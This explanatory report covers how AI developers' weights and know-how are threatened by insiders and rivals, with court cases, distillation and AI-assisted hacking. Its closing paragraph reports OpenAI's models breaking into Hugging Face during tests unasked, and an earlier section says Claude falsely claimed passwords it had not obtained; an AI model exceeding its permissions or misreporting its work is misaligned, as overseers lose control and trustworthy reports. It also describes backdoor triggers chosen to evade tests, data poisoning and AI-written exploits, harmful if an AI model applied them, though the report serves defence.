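# Protecting AI Developers from Insiders and Competitors: Threats, Defences and Costs

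## What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

An AI developer is any organisation that trains AI models or substantially modifies them, whether a frontier company such as OpenAI or Google, a start-up or a university group. Most of what it owns is information. A finished model consists of *model weights*, the numbers that training adjusts to make the model work, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The weights are part of the *development infrastructure*, which also includes the code, data, computing clusters, software tools, records and premises used to build models. The developer also has *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that make training cheaper or models better, which exist partly in people's heads.

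Insiders and competitors both threaten these assets. Insiders work for the developer or its suppliers and misuse their access. Competitors, which can be companies or states, want to copy the assets or damage them. Companies have always guarded trade secrets, but RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gave a newer reason for doing so. If future models carry risks to national security, their theft harms the public as well as the shareholders. Some developers already treat foreign intelligence services as opponents. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA.

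### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harms by what the victim loses. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can read information, and a developer loses it when someone copies the weights of an unreleased model. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered data, code or models without authorisation. An attacker can break it by giving a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Availability* means that systems work when people need them, and an attacker can disrupt it by flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding.

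Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that confidentiality, integrity and availability get very uneven attention. Outages cost revenue directly, so companies work to prevent them without being urged to. RAND published a threat model for confidentiality in 2024. Tampering can also damage a company's reputation, but Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable framework for integrity. Their point about availability is convincing for a chatbot with paying customers, but less so for a training cluster, where a week's outage only delays a model.

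The best-documented guidance focuses mainly on theft. RAND's study covers only the copying of weights. Its sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), addresses integrity and availability only where they affect secrecy. For example, security staff at frontier companies worry that an attacker could poison training data so that the resulting model later leaks the developer's secrets.

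### How a model is built, and where it is exposed

Building a general-purpose model takes several stages, which overlap in practice and are sometimes carried out by different developers (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). At each stage, an attacker could find something to steal, alter or stop. Ordinary software security does not protect against all of these attacks. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 classes of weakness, from the training data to the user interface, most of which differ fundamentally from conventional software flaws.

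Developers and data workers first gather raw data, much of it from the internet. They then clean it, remove duplicates and harmful content, put it into a standard format, and label some of it by hand. Stealing the raw text often gains a rival little, since developers tend to scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and the rival can do the same. The filtering methods are worth more. Tampering is a greater worry than theft at this stage, because an outsider can plant material on public websites in the hope that a developer collects it (*data poisoning*), though the outsider can't control whether it gets through the filters. Developers later refine the model with mostly private data, and there an insider has the advantage, because they can study the filters first. Deleting a cleaned dataset would also delay all the work that depends on it.

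The developer also has to protect the code that defines the model's structure and runs the training. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, and stealing it gives a thief a working record of what the developer has learned. Much of the surrounding software is open source, written by people the developer has never met. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even weak attackers could get in through such components. Someone who can edit the code can also plant bugs or inefficiencies that slow the whole effort. Banerjee and Aarne do not analyse this kind of sabotage but call it quite plausible, especially in an arms race between the United States and China.

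Training then runs on a cluster, a large group of specialised processors working together. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The cluster brings data, code and weights into one place. If an attacker halts it, every hour of downtime wastes costly machine time.

During the training run, developers save *checkpoints*, which are snapshots of the model's weights. A late checkpoint is close to the finished model, so each one is another copy to guard, and RAND lists poorly secured extra copies among the ways attackers could get the weights. Checkpoints can also help developers detect tampering. Developers record the model's error rate with each snapshot, and Banerjee and Aarne reason that crude damage to the weights would show up as a sudden jump in that rate. They worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned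 model separately and swaps it for the real one. If an attacker destroys the checkpoints, the developer has to repeat the training saved in them.

Before release, developers test the model's abilities and dangers. The content of the tests is worth stealing because a saboteur who knows it can choose a backdoor trigger that the tests never contain. In one scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the backdoor stays dormant until the model encounters a particular company's name. Attackers can also break in through the test environments, or disable them to delay a launch. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters story from 2026, cites three people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models. OpenAI replied that it now does.

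After a model is released, the developer can't isolate it because customers expect it to be online at all hours. Anyone with an account can send it questions, collect the answers and train another model on them. This technique, called *distillation*, copies the model's abilities without access to its weights. An outage now hurts customers as well as the developer. If the developer publishes the weights, there is no secret left to protect in that model, but users still need assurance that the copy they download is genuine.

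### Why weights and insights need different protection

The weights of a frontier model are effectively one very large file. RAND put the size at terabytes in 2024 and expected it to grow. Such a large transfer takes time and is easier to notice or block, which helps the defender. Few people need to read the whole file, because most work with a model goes through an interface that accepts questions and returns answers. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a small number of servers, never on a laptop, and concentrate its defences there.

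None of this works well for an insight, which may sit in source code, a design document, a chat message and several researchers' memories at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some insights can pass in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. Even valuable insights can be compact. Participants in the study's workshop thought that something like the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer design behind most current language models, could escape through an overheard phone call. Many people also need insights to do their jobs, whereas hardly anyone needs to carry the weights away.

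NDTV reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that the repository does not contain the weights and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, restricted repositories. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can protect its weights well while leaving much of its know-how open to a large share of its staff.

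Anyone with the computers to run stolen weights can use them at once. A developer needs data, engineers and a cluster to use a stolen insight, but can then apply it to every model it builds. The gain can be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months. A well-equipped competitor may therefore prefer the insight, while a group with little computing power has more use for the weights. Some insights lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently, so a developer has to judge how long each secret is worth keeping.

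Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain insights. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six, most of which depend on people talking, remembering or being overheard. Their ratings rest on the judgement of 20 experts and a literature review, so they are informed opinion about what is feasible and do not measure how often each route succeeds. Weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so a developer that wants to keep its insights has to secure the weights first.

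### Insiders

*Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, repair staff and former employees. Insiders do harm for quite different reasons.

A malicious insider acts for personal gain or out of grievance. CISA mentions missed promotions and bonuses, dismissal, and the false hope that stolen files will advance a career. A coerced insider may have neither motive, and so may show no resentment for colleagues to notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a common method of coercion, in which an adversary talks an employee into a small favour that seems harmless, then reveals that it was a serious or even criminal breach and threatens to report it.

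A *planted insider* takes a job in order to serve an outside party, or agrees to serve one after being hired. Preparing someone to win a sensitive post is expensive, but an intelligence service that does this on a large scale can use agents it trained long before it chose the target. The planted employee may look like an excellent hire because the adversary has prepared them to be one.

Careless insiders intend no harm. The overview *Malicious Insider Threats* separates honest mistakes, which better training or procedures may prevent, from negligence, which may call for more engaged staff. Sending an email to the wrong address is a mistake, while knowingly ignoring the rule about security updates is negligence. CISA's revised guide still covers mistakes, negligence and malice, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists AI and remote work among the additions.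 Careless talk matters especially in AI research, which grew out of universities where people discuss their work openly. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI trains its staff with the scenario of a friendly parent at a playground who asks about their work and turns out to be a spy.

These categories describe a person at one moment. Someone who joined honestly can later run into debt, develop a grievance or be approached by an outsider, so a background check on the first day gives less assurance than it seems to. Seniority alone doesn't show who is a risk either. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, while junior researchers handle training data and weights directly and attract less notice.

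### Rivals, states and the overlap between them

A commercial rival mainly wants to save time and money, and copying is a surer way to do that than tampering. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal and other financially motivated groups off their list of likely saboteurs because corrupting a model makes little money. That reasoning applies better to a ransomware gang than to a competitor. Banerjee and Aarne do not examine whether a competitor could gain customers if another company's model were delayed or discredited.

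States have wider aims, including military advantage and disrupting an opponent's industry, and they have far more to spend. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources, each matched to a security level. An industrial espionage group falls in the class of operations with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. A standard operation by a leading state service is comparable to 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. The few operations that the most capable states rank highest are in a class with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, as well as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. These figures define the classes and do not measure actual operations. States show some restraint because discovery would damage their diplomatic relations and perhaps bring retaliation.

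In practice, the threats from companies and states overlap. A state can lend trained agents and legal cover to a company it backs, and the company has engineers and computing clusters, which an intelligence service may lack, to put a stolen training recipe to use. An investment or grant that looked innocent can later be used to force access. States also recruit employees inside companies, who are then both insiders and agents of a foreign intelligence service.

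The case of an OpenAI engineer, whom US authorities charged in October 2026 over a hidden recorder, shows how hard it can be to tell a competitor from a state. NDTV reports that he regularly communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family who sought to bring him into a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and such a venture could count as either. The charge does not settle the question. His lawyer, whom Mint quotes, called the allegations out of character and pointed out that the charge concerns only a recording statute, not trade-secret theft or acting as a foreign agent. Defenders seldom know who is behind an approach, so it makes sense to plan around attackers' resources, as RAND does, rather than their identity.

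### Where each attacker starts

An insider already has a badge, a working account and colleagues' trust, and often knows where monitoring is weak. But an insider is limited by having only one person's permissions and skills, and by the prospect of prosecution.

An outside rival can try to get inside access or work from the released product alone. It can break in through unpatched software, a stolen password or a supplier, or it can pay or pressure an insider. It can also hire people away, which is usually lawful, and former employees may not realise that something they remember is a trade secret. Without access, it can train its own model on the product's answers, which is called distillation, or infer parts of the design from test results and response times. Experts disagreed widely about how much of a model an outsider could reconstruct from its answers.

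RAND nevertheless puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates and industrial spies, because it judges that robust defence against each takes a comparable investment. It adds that the measures overlap only in part. Stronger perimeter security does little to stop an employee who already has access, and vetting employees doesn't patch a server. The overlap is largest after a break-in, because an outsider using a stolen account looks like an employee in the access records. Limits on what any single account can copy or change therefore work against both.

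## What insiders and rivals have done so far

Most public evidence about attacks on AI developers comes from court cases, nearly all of which concern copying. Convictions, lawsuits and government warnings differ greatly in strength as evidence, and several disputes from 2026 are unresolved.

### Theft by an employee

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helped the chips in its data centres run AI work efficiently, which gave him legitimate access to confidential designs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded Google's files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, about twice as many as when they first charged him in 2024. The files contained know-how for building a training cluster, rather than a finished model. They covered Google's custom AI chips, the machines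 built around them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

Google logged employees' file transfers and ran a data loss prevention system that monitored certain transfers out of its network. Ding copied text from the original files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors alleged that this got him past the system, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The uploads still left traces in Google's activity records, where investigators later found them.

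Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, to build software for managing training clusters. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company. In a document he sent to Zhisuan's members, he claimed experience with Google's platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it".

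Google first caught Ding on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. About three weeks later, Google learned that he had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. According to prosecutors, Google only then locked his laptop, searched his past activity and discovered the earlier year of uploads. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China. By that time, Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

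In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages of confidential material, and prosecutors showed that he had downloaded the secrets to his own computer shortly before resigning, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The defence also disputed that the documents were trade secrets.

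In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions but upheld his theft convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He ruled that there was insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, which the espionage counts required. In September he sentenced Ding to about a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing against the espionage ruling. A Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried describes Ding as having given the material to China, which goes further than the remaining convictions.

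Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Other developers should worry that even such a theft went unnoticed for so long. Google had logs, badges, cameras and a team to review them, but took 19 months to discover the first uploads. It might have taken longer if Ding had not gone on stage to raise money.

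In October 2026, the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related companies. It said MiraclePlus had financed Zhisuan. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing, but the indictment describes an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions. The sanctions are a government decision and add no evidence to what prosecutors proved at trial.

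### Staff who move to a rival

Ding wanted to run his own company, but developers more often have to worry about someone who leaves for an established competitor and takes files with them. OpenAI has faced two large lawsuits over this.

Apple sued in July 2026, after hundreds of its employees moved to OpenAI, which is developing consumer devices. Apple alleges that former staff used Apple computers to download files about unannounced products. It also alleges that people already at OpenAI advised candidates on what to take and how to get round Apple's internal controls, as Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) reports. The dispute is about hardware, but someone could take training code in the same way.

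OpenAI denies the allegations and argues that Apple is trying to stop its employees from leaving. Apple's forensic expert concluded that Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer, used a file containing trade secrets in March 2026, while OpenAI's forensic expert disputes how the file was used. On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over interview guides and other hiring material. He called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken" (Schliep, 2026, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). He refused, for now, to give Apple early access to OpenAI's hardware research.

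At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. OpenAI volunteered not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Davila can enforce that promise, but it is not an admission, and no court has yet decided whether any theft occurred.

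Hours before the hearing, OpenAI said that an employee who had come from Apple and later returned there had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. It said the employee had also presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple answered that it had found no evidence for this and that OpenAI was trying to distract the court. If both companies' accusations are true, employees moving between them took confidential information in both directions.

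Elon Musk's company xAI had less success with its suit against OpenAI, which claimed that eight former employees took confidential information, including source code related to its chatbot Grok, when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced the theft or that the engineers used stolen secrets once they worked there. She said that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent" (Qazinform, *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*). She allowed xAI to try again, but in June 2026 she dismissed the case with prejudice, which means that xAI can't refile the same claim (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*). By then the argument centred on one engineer, Xuechen Li, and Lin found that xAI had failed to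 show that OpenAI induced him to take secrets (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*).

Lin's rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and leave open whether any engineer took xAI's code. Apple has probably got further because it alleges coaching by OpenAI's staff and can cite a forensic report. This standard is uncomfortable for a developer that loses people to a rival, because the developer can often see from its own logs what a departing employee copied, but the evidence of what the new employer asked for or used is on the new employer's systems.

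### Paying someone else's employee

The clearest public dispute over a planted insider is between Rippling and Deel, which sell competing payroll and personnel software. Rippling sued in 2025, accusing Deel of paying an employee in Rippling's Dublin office to search internal systems and pass on what he found. Rippling says it mentioned a decoy chat channel in a letter to Deel and then watched the employee search for it. He later said in a sworn statement to an Irish court that Deel had paid him to spy. Deel denies wrongdoing.

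If Rippling's account of the trap is accurate, the decoy connects Deel to the employee more directly than an ordinary access log could, because it shows that information travelled from Deel to the person searching, not just that someone opened a file. The employee's statement also helps Rippling, though he had his own legal position to consider when he made it. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* that a judge had refused to exclude a key witness and had sent Deel's main counterclaims to arbitration. The central accusation has not yet been tried.

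Runlayer (2026), a start-up that helps businesses deploy AI agents, now accuses Rippling of misusing its secrets during a commercial relationship of nearly a year, which included a product trial. Runlayer says its chief executive received a text from someone inside Rippling about an internal project to build "essentially a clone". These claims come from the plaintiff's press statement, so they give only one side. The dispute still illustrates a problem for small developers, which have to show their products to large customers that may be able to build rival versions.

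In at least one proven case, an outsider paid an insider at a technology company. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, was convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia and sentenced to 42 months in prison. Prosecutors said he passed on private information about critics of the kingdom in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Mint. The buyer was a state that wanted users' data rather than technology, but a rival could pay an insider for training code in much the same way.

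### Distillation and false job applicants

A competitor can also copy a model's abilities without recruiting anyone. In September 2026 three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA, warned that six China-based AI companies had used distillation on a large scale. The companies allegedly extracted abilities from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

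That phrase doesn't measure how much the six companies gained. Judging that would require knowing how many accounts they used, how many answers they collected and how much their models improved as a result. Even a very large number of questions could be innocent, because an ordinary business customer can send millions. The developer has to infer the purpose from the pattern of questions and from who is behind the accounts. American developers hold much of that evidence, and they compete with the companies under suspicion.

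A government warning is also weaker evidence than a verdict, because no court has tested the evidence behind it. China's commerce ministry responded to the Ding sanctions by saying that the country's progress in AI came from research and investment and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). That statement doesn't directly address the distillation claims. File theft and distillation also differ legally, because an employee who copies confidential files takes something the company kept secret, while a customer who collects answers has material the company chose to send out, even if training on it breaks the terms of service.

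There is even less public evidence of the threat from false applicants. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator in a filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Constantin reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing of state-backed actors and competitors pressuring staff after they join.

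Companies list many unlikely dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits. The statement about false identities is stronger than the usual warning because Anthropic describes something that has already happened. It does not establish who the applicants worked for, and some people who lie about their identity may only want the salary. An applicant would also still have to be hired and given access to secrets, which is why applicant screening matters.

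### Why theft outnumbers sabotage

All these disputes, like the case of the recording device in an OpenAI conference room, are about taking information. Far fewer cases of sabotage are publicly known. In the best-known case, ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training.

Part of the explanation may be that theft is more rewarding, since a thief keeps most of the gain while a saboteur shares it with other rivals. Edward Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, modelled colleagues who compete for promotion and can get ahead either by working harder or by damaging each other's work. A larger gap between the winner's pay and the loser's encourages both. Kai Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, found that sabotage is mainly a tactic for contests with few rivals. Damaging one rival improves everyone else's chances too, but the saboteur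 alone bears the effort and risk.

Suppose *n* developers, each with a strength of 1, compete for one prize, and each developer's chance of winning equals its share of their total strength. Each starts with a chance of 1/*n*. If one developer knocks out a rival, its chance rises to 1/(*n* − 1). If it instead steals know-how that doubles its strength, the total strength rises to *n* + 1 and its chance becomes 2/(*n* + 1).

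| Developers in the contest | Chance at the start | Chance after knocking out one rival | Chance after doubling own strength by theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Sabotage is worth more than theft when there are two developers, the same when there are three, and less when there are four or more. The crossing point depends on the assumptions. The assumption that theft doubles a developer's strength is arbitrary, and the assumption that sabotage knocks a rival out completely overstates its value, since most real attacks would only cause a delay. But whatever figures one chooses, the benefit of removing a single rival shrinks quickly as the number of developers grows.

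Stolen files are also easier to use in a new job, and taking them is easier to explain innocently, than corrupting a training run would be. An engineer who changes jobs can bring files that support skills the new employer will pay for, and can claim, as Ding did, to have wanted a record of their own work.

This reasoning gives little reassurance in two situations. The first is when a government cares about only one opponent. That is close to a two-player contest, where sabotage benefits the saboteur most, and the arms race between the United States and China that Banerjee and Aarne had in mind could become one. The second is when an employee has a grievance. Such an employee may not be competing for the prize at all, and if they want to hurt the company, they won't care that its rivals also benefit.

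The other possibility is that sabotage happens more often than the record suggests, because people fail to notice it or keep quiet about it. This is plausible because sabotage can be easier to hide than theft. A thief usually has to use the stolen material, which can expose them. Ding presented his company to investors, and the engineers in the Apple case went to work for a competitor. A saboteur can do the damage and then carry on as normal, while colleagues look for a software bug or a faulty chip.

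Victims may also have less reason to disclose sabotage than theft. A lawsuit over stolen secrets may win damages or a court order that slows a rival down, whereas announcing sabotage may gain a company very little and would tell its customers that someone tampered with its models. If the culprit is an employee, the company can dismiss them without making the incident public.

Poor detection can't be the whole explanation, though, because theft is also hard to notice. Google missed Ding's uploads for more than a year even though its own systems had recorded them. Companies also have reasons to hide a theft, such as embarrassment in front of investors. Among commercial rivals, theft is probably more common than sabotage because the incentives for it seem stronger. How much more common is unclear, and the small number of known sabotage cases is weak evidence that sabotage is rare. Developers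 could get better evidence by re-examining past training failures for signs of tampering, or by sharing incidents with each other confidentially.

### How often it happens

These cases can't be used to calculate a rate of insider theft, because they include only people who were caught and publicly named. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses security for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", as Mint reports. He may be right that others exist, but he gave no data for the ratio, and his firm could gain business if companies believed it.

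Calculating a rate also requires a total. The Apple case comes closest to providing one, since hundreds of employees moved to OpenAI and Apple's lawyer told the judge that only "a few" of them had done wrong. That would be a low share, but it is one side's estimate in an unfinished case, and it leaves out anyone who took files without leaving a trace.

The mix of known cases also depends on who is looking. The Ding prosecution came through a US government strike force that exists to keep advanced technology away from authoritarian states, so it is no surprise that the strike force's best-known AI case involves China. This does not show that Chinese nationals, or people with ties to China, commit most thefts. Google, Apple and xAI can also afford investigators and lawyers, while a university group or a small start-up may never find out that someone copied its work, and may not be able to sue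 if it does.

The cluster of cases in 2026 does not prove that theft is increasing. Employees may be stealing more, but companies may also be searching harder, or have more reason to sue now that the secrets are worth so much. The methods used in these cases are more useful to a defender than the number of cases. For example, a developer can check whether its systems would detect someone sending confidential text out through a notes application, or using an employee's badge to enter the office while that employee is abroad.

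## How much AI lowers the cost of an attack

Linwei Ding, a Google employee, took the company's files using a notes application and a personal cloud account. An outsider would first have had to break in, which used to take rare skills and often months of work. Since 2025, AI has sharply reduced the skill and time needed to break in. It has been much less help to insiders, who already have access, or to attackers trying to stay hidden afterwards.

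### The steps of an attack

An attacker has to find a target, understand the systems around it, get in, do the damage and avoid discovery. An outsider starts with public material such as job adverts, conference talks and staff profiles, and a language model can sort through this in minutes. Working out which secret is worth stealing is harder, because the answer is usually not public. Employees often know it already, or can find it with the company's internal search tool.

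Attackers have to read a lot of unfamiliar code to understand a developer's systems. AI agents, which are programs that let a language model run tools and act on the results with little supervision, can do this cheaply once they have the code. Outsiders can download the open-source software that a developer relies on, but they can't read the developer's private code until they have broken in. Insiders may therefore gain more from AI agents. For example, an engineer on a product team who can open the training code but has never worked on it can make up for that inexperience by asking a model to explain the code, though this gives them no new permissions.

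AI most clearly reduces the effort of breaking in. Breaking into a computer through a software flaw takes an *exploit*, a piece of code that turns the flaw into control of the machine, and until recently only specialists could write a good one. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Heelan switched on modern protections and gave the agents various goals and restrictions. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. Those built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all six, and those built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved four.

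Heelan thinks defenders should prepare for many parts of an attack to be industrialised. Exploit-writing suits this well because attackers can run the target software on their own machines, where failed attempts raise no alarm, and can test clearly whether an exploit works. An agent can fail hundreds of times, and the attacker pays only for the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. However, Heelan gave his agents the flaw to exploit, and QuickJS is far smaller than a web browser.

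AI helps less with the theft or sabotage itself. It doesn't make several terabytes copy faster over a company's outgoing connection, and a saboteur still needs permission to change a training run or a way around the controls. AI does help a thief sort through stolen material, for instance by transcribing and searching hours of recorded meetings.

Avoiding discovery is probably the hardest step for AI to make easier. An attacker can't rehearse inside a victim's network, because the first mistake may raise an alarm, and can't see everything the defenders record. A thief also has to use the stolen material without drawing attention, which Ding failed to do. Using AI can add to the evidence, because AI companies and employers may keep the questions people type.

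### Three outsiders and two models

In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a security company that uses AI to look for software flaws, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) reports that the researchers gained access to OpenAI's shared code repository less than 72 hours after their first discovery. They combined a flaw in Discourse, the third-party software that runs OpenAI's community forum, with a mistake in OpenAI's own sign-in system. To prove they had access, they proposed a harmless change to a file in the repository.

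A newer model, released while the attack was under way, probably made it possible. The team first asked a special version of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic makes available to qualified security practitioners, for code to exploit the forum flaw, but the code didn't work. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the team had working code, Mint reports. The people and the flaw were the same, but this is a single comparison, and the failed attempts may have made the newer model's task easier.

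Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, estimated that the break-in would have taken him two to three months without Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. He thought that models released since then could cut that to less than a day. The three worked for three days, so they put in at most nine person-days, compared with roughly 40 to 65 working days in his estimate. On those figures, AI cut the labour to between a seventh and a quarter of what it would have been. However, Pedhapati was guessing about an attack he never carried out by hand, and his company sells AI security testing.

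TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026) reports that the team spent under $3,000 on AI tokens. It also reports that the exploit took two months, while Hacktron's timeline is less than three days. Hacktron says that its research into the underlying flaw lasted several months and included other companies' software, so the token bill may cover more than the OpenAI break-in. The amount is plausible either way. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* summarises an earlier test in which one researcher got Claude to write an exploit for an outdated version of the Chrome browser's engine. That took a week, $2,283 in model fees and about 20 hours of the researcher's help. In both tests, the specialists' time was probably worth more than the tokens.

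OpenAI paid Hacktron a $6,500 reward but had authorised only part of the test. OpenAI says that its reward programme explicitly excluded the forum and that the payment was for the flaw on its own side. The companies evidently stayed on good terms, because Hacktron has since announced on its website that OpenAI is working with it to find vulnerabilities.

The break-in is good evidence of what experts can do with AI, but much weaker evidence of what less skilled people can do. The same three-person team had previously hacked Apple, Google and Facebook, according to CBS News. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, told the Wall Street Journal that until last year only a few thousand people had the expertise to find such bugs, and that AI agents now make it possible for less skilled people. He may well be right, but a break-in by experienced hackers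 doesn't show that.

Hacktron also left the later steps of an attack untested. The researchers sent OpenAI their first report several hours before they demonstrated access through an employee's account, so nobody knows whether OpenAI would have noticed a hostile intruder. They stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data. OpenAI says it keeps its model weights outside the code repository, so a thief seeking the weights would have had to find another system and move far more data out of it.

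### How fast the tools are improving

ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real flaws in popular software, provides broader evidence than one break-in. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes its main results. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected security partners, succeeded on only 157 tasks, or about 17%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, GPT-5.4 solved 54, and every other combination of model and agent software solved fewer than 15. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6. All of these models predate the one that worked for Hacktron.

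The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also measures how well they carry out longer attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested models on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. With the same token limit, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Claude Mythos Preview later completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

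The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, and in 2026 it shortened the estimate to under five months. In a year, the length would almost triple at the earlier rate and grow more than fivefold at the later one.

Doubling the length of task a model can complete does not halve the cost of an attack, because a real attacker also has to deal with defenders. The simulated network had none, and the institute did not penalise models for actions that would have set off an alarm. Its results are therefore a better guide to how well models can break into and move through a network than to how well they can avoid discovery.

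In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. By its account, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and human operators stepped in at only a few decision points. Outside researchers were sceptical, partly because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that other security companies use to check such claims. Anthropic also reported that Claude had sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, which an operator would have to spend time checking. The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the work done, so it doesn't show how much the campaign would have cost without AI.

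OpenAI found that its own models had carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security tests and without being asked to. The intrusion is therefore not an example of a cheaper attack by a rival or insider.

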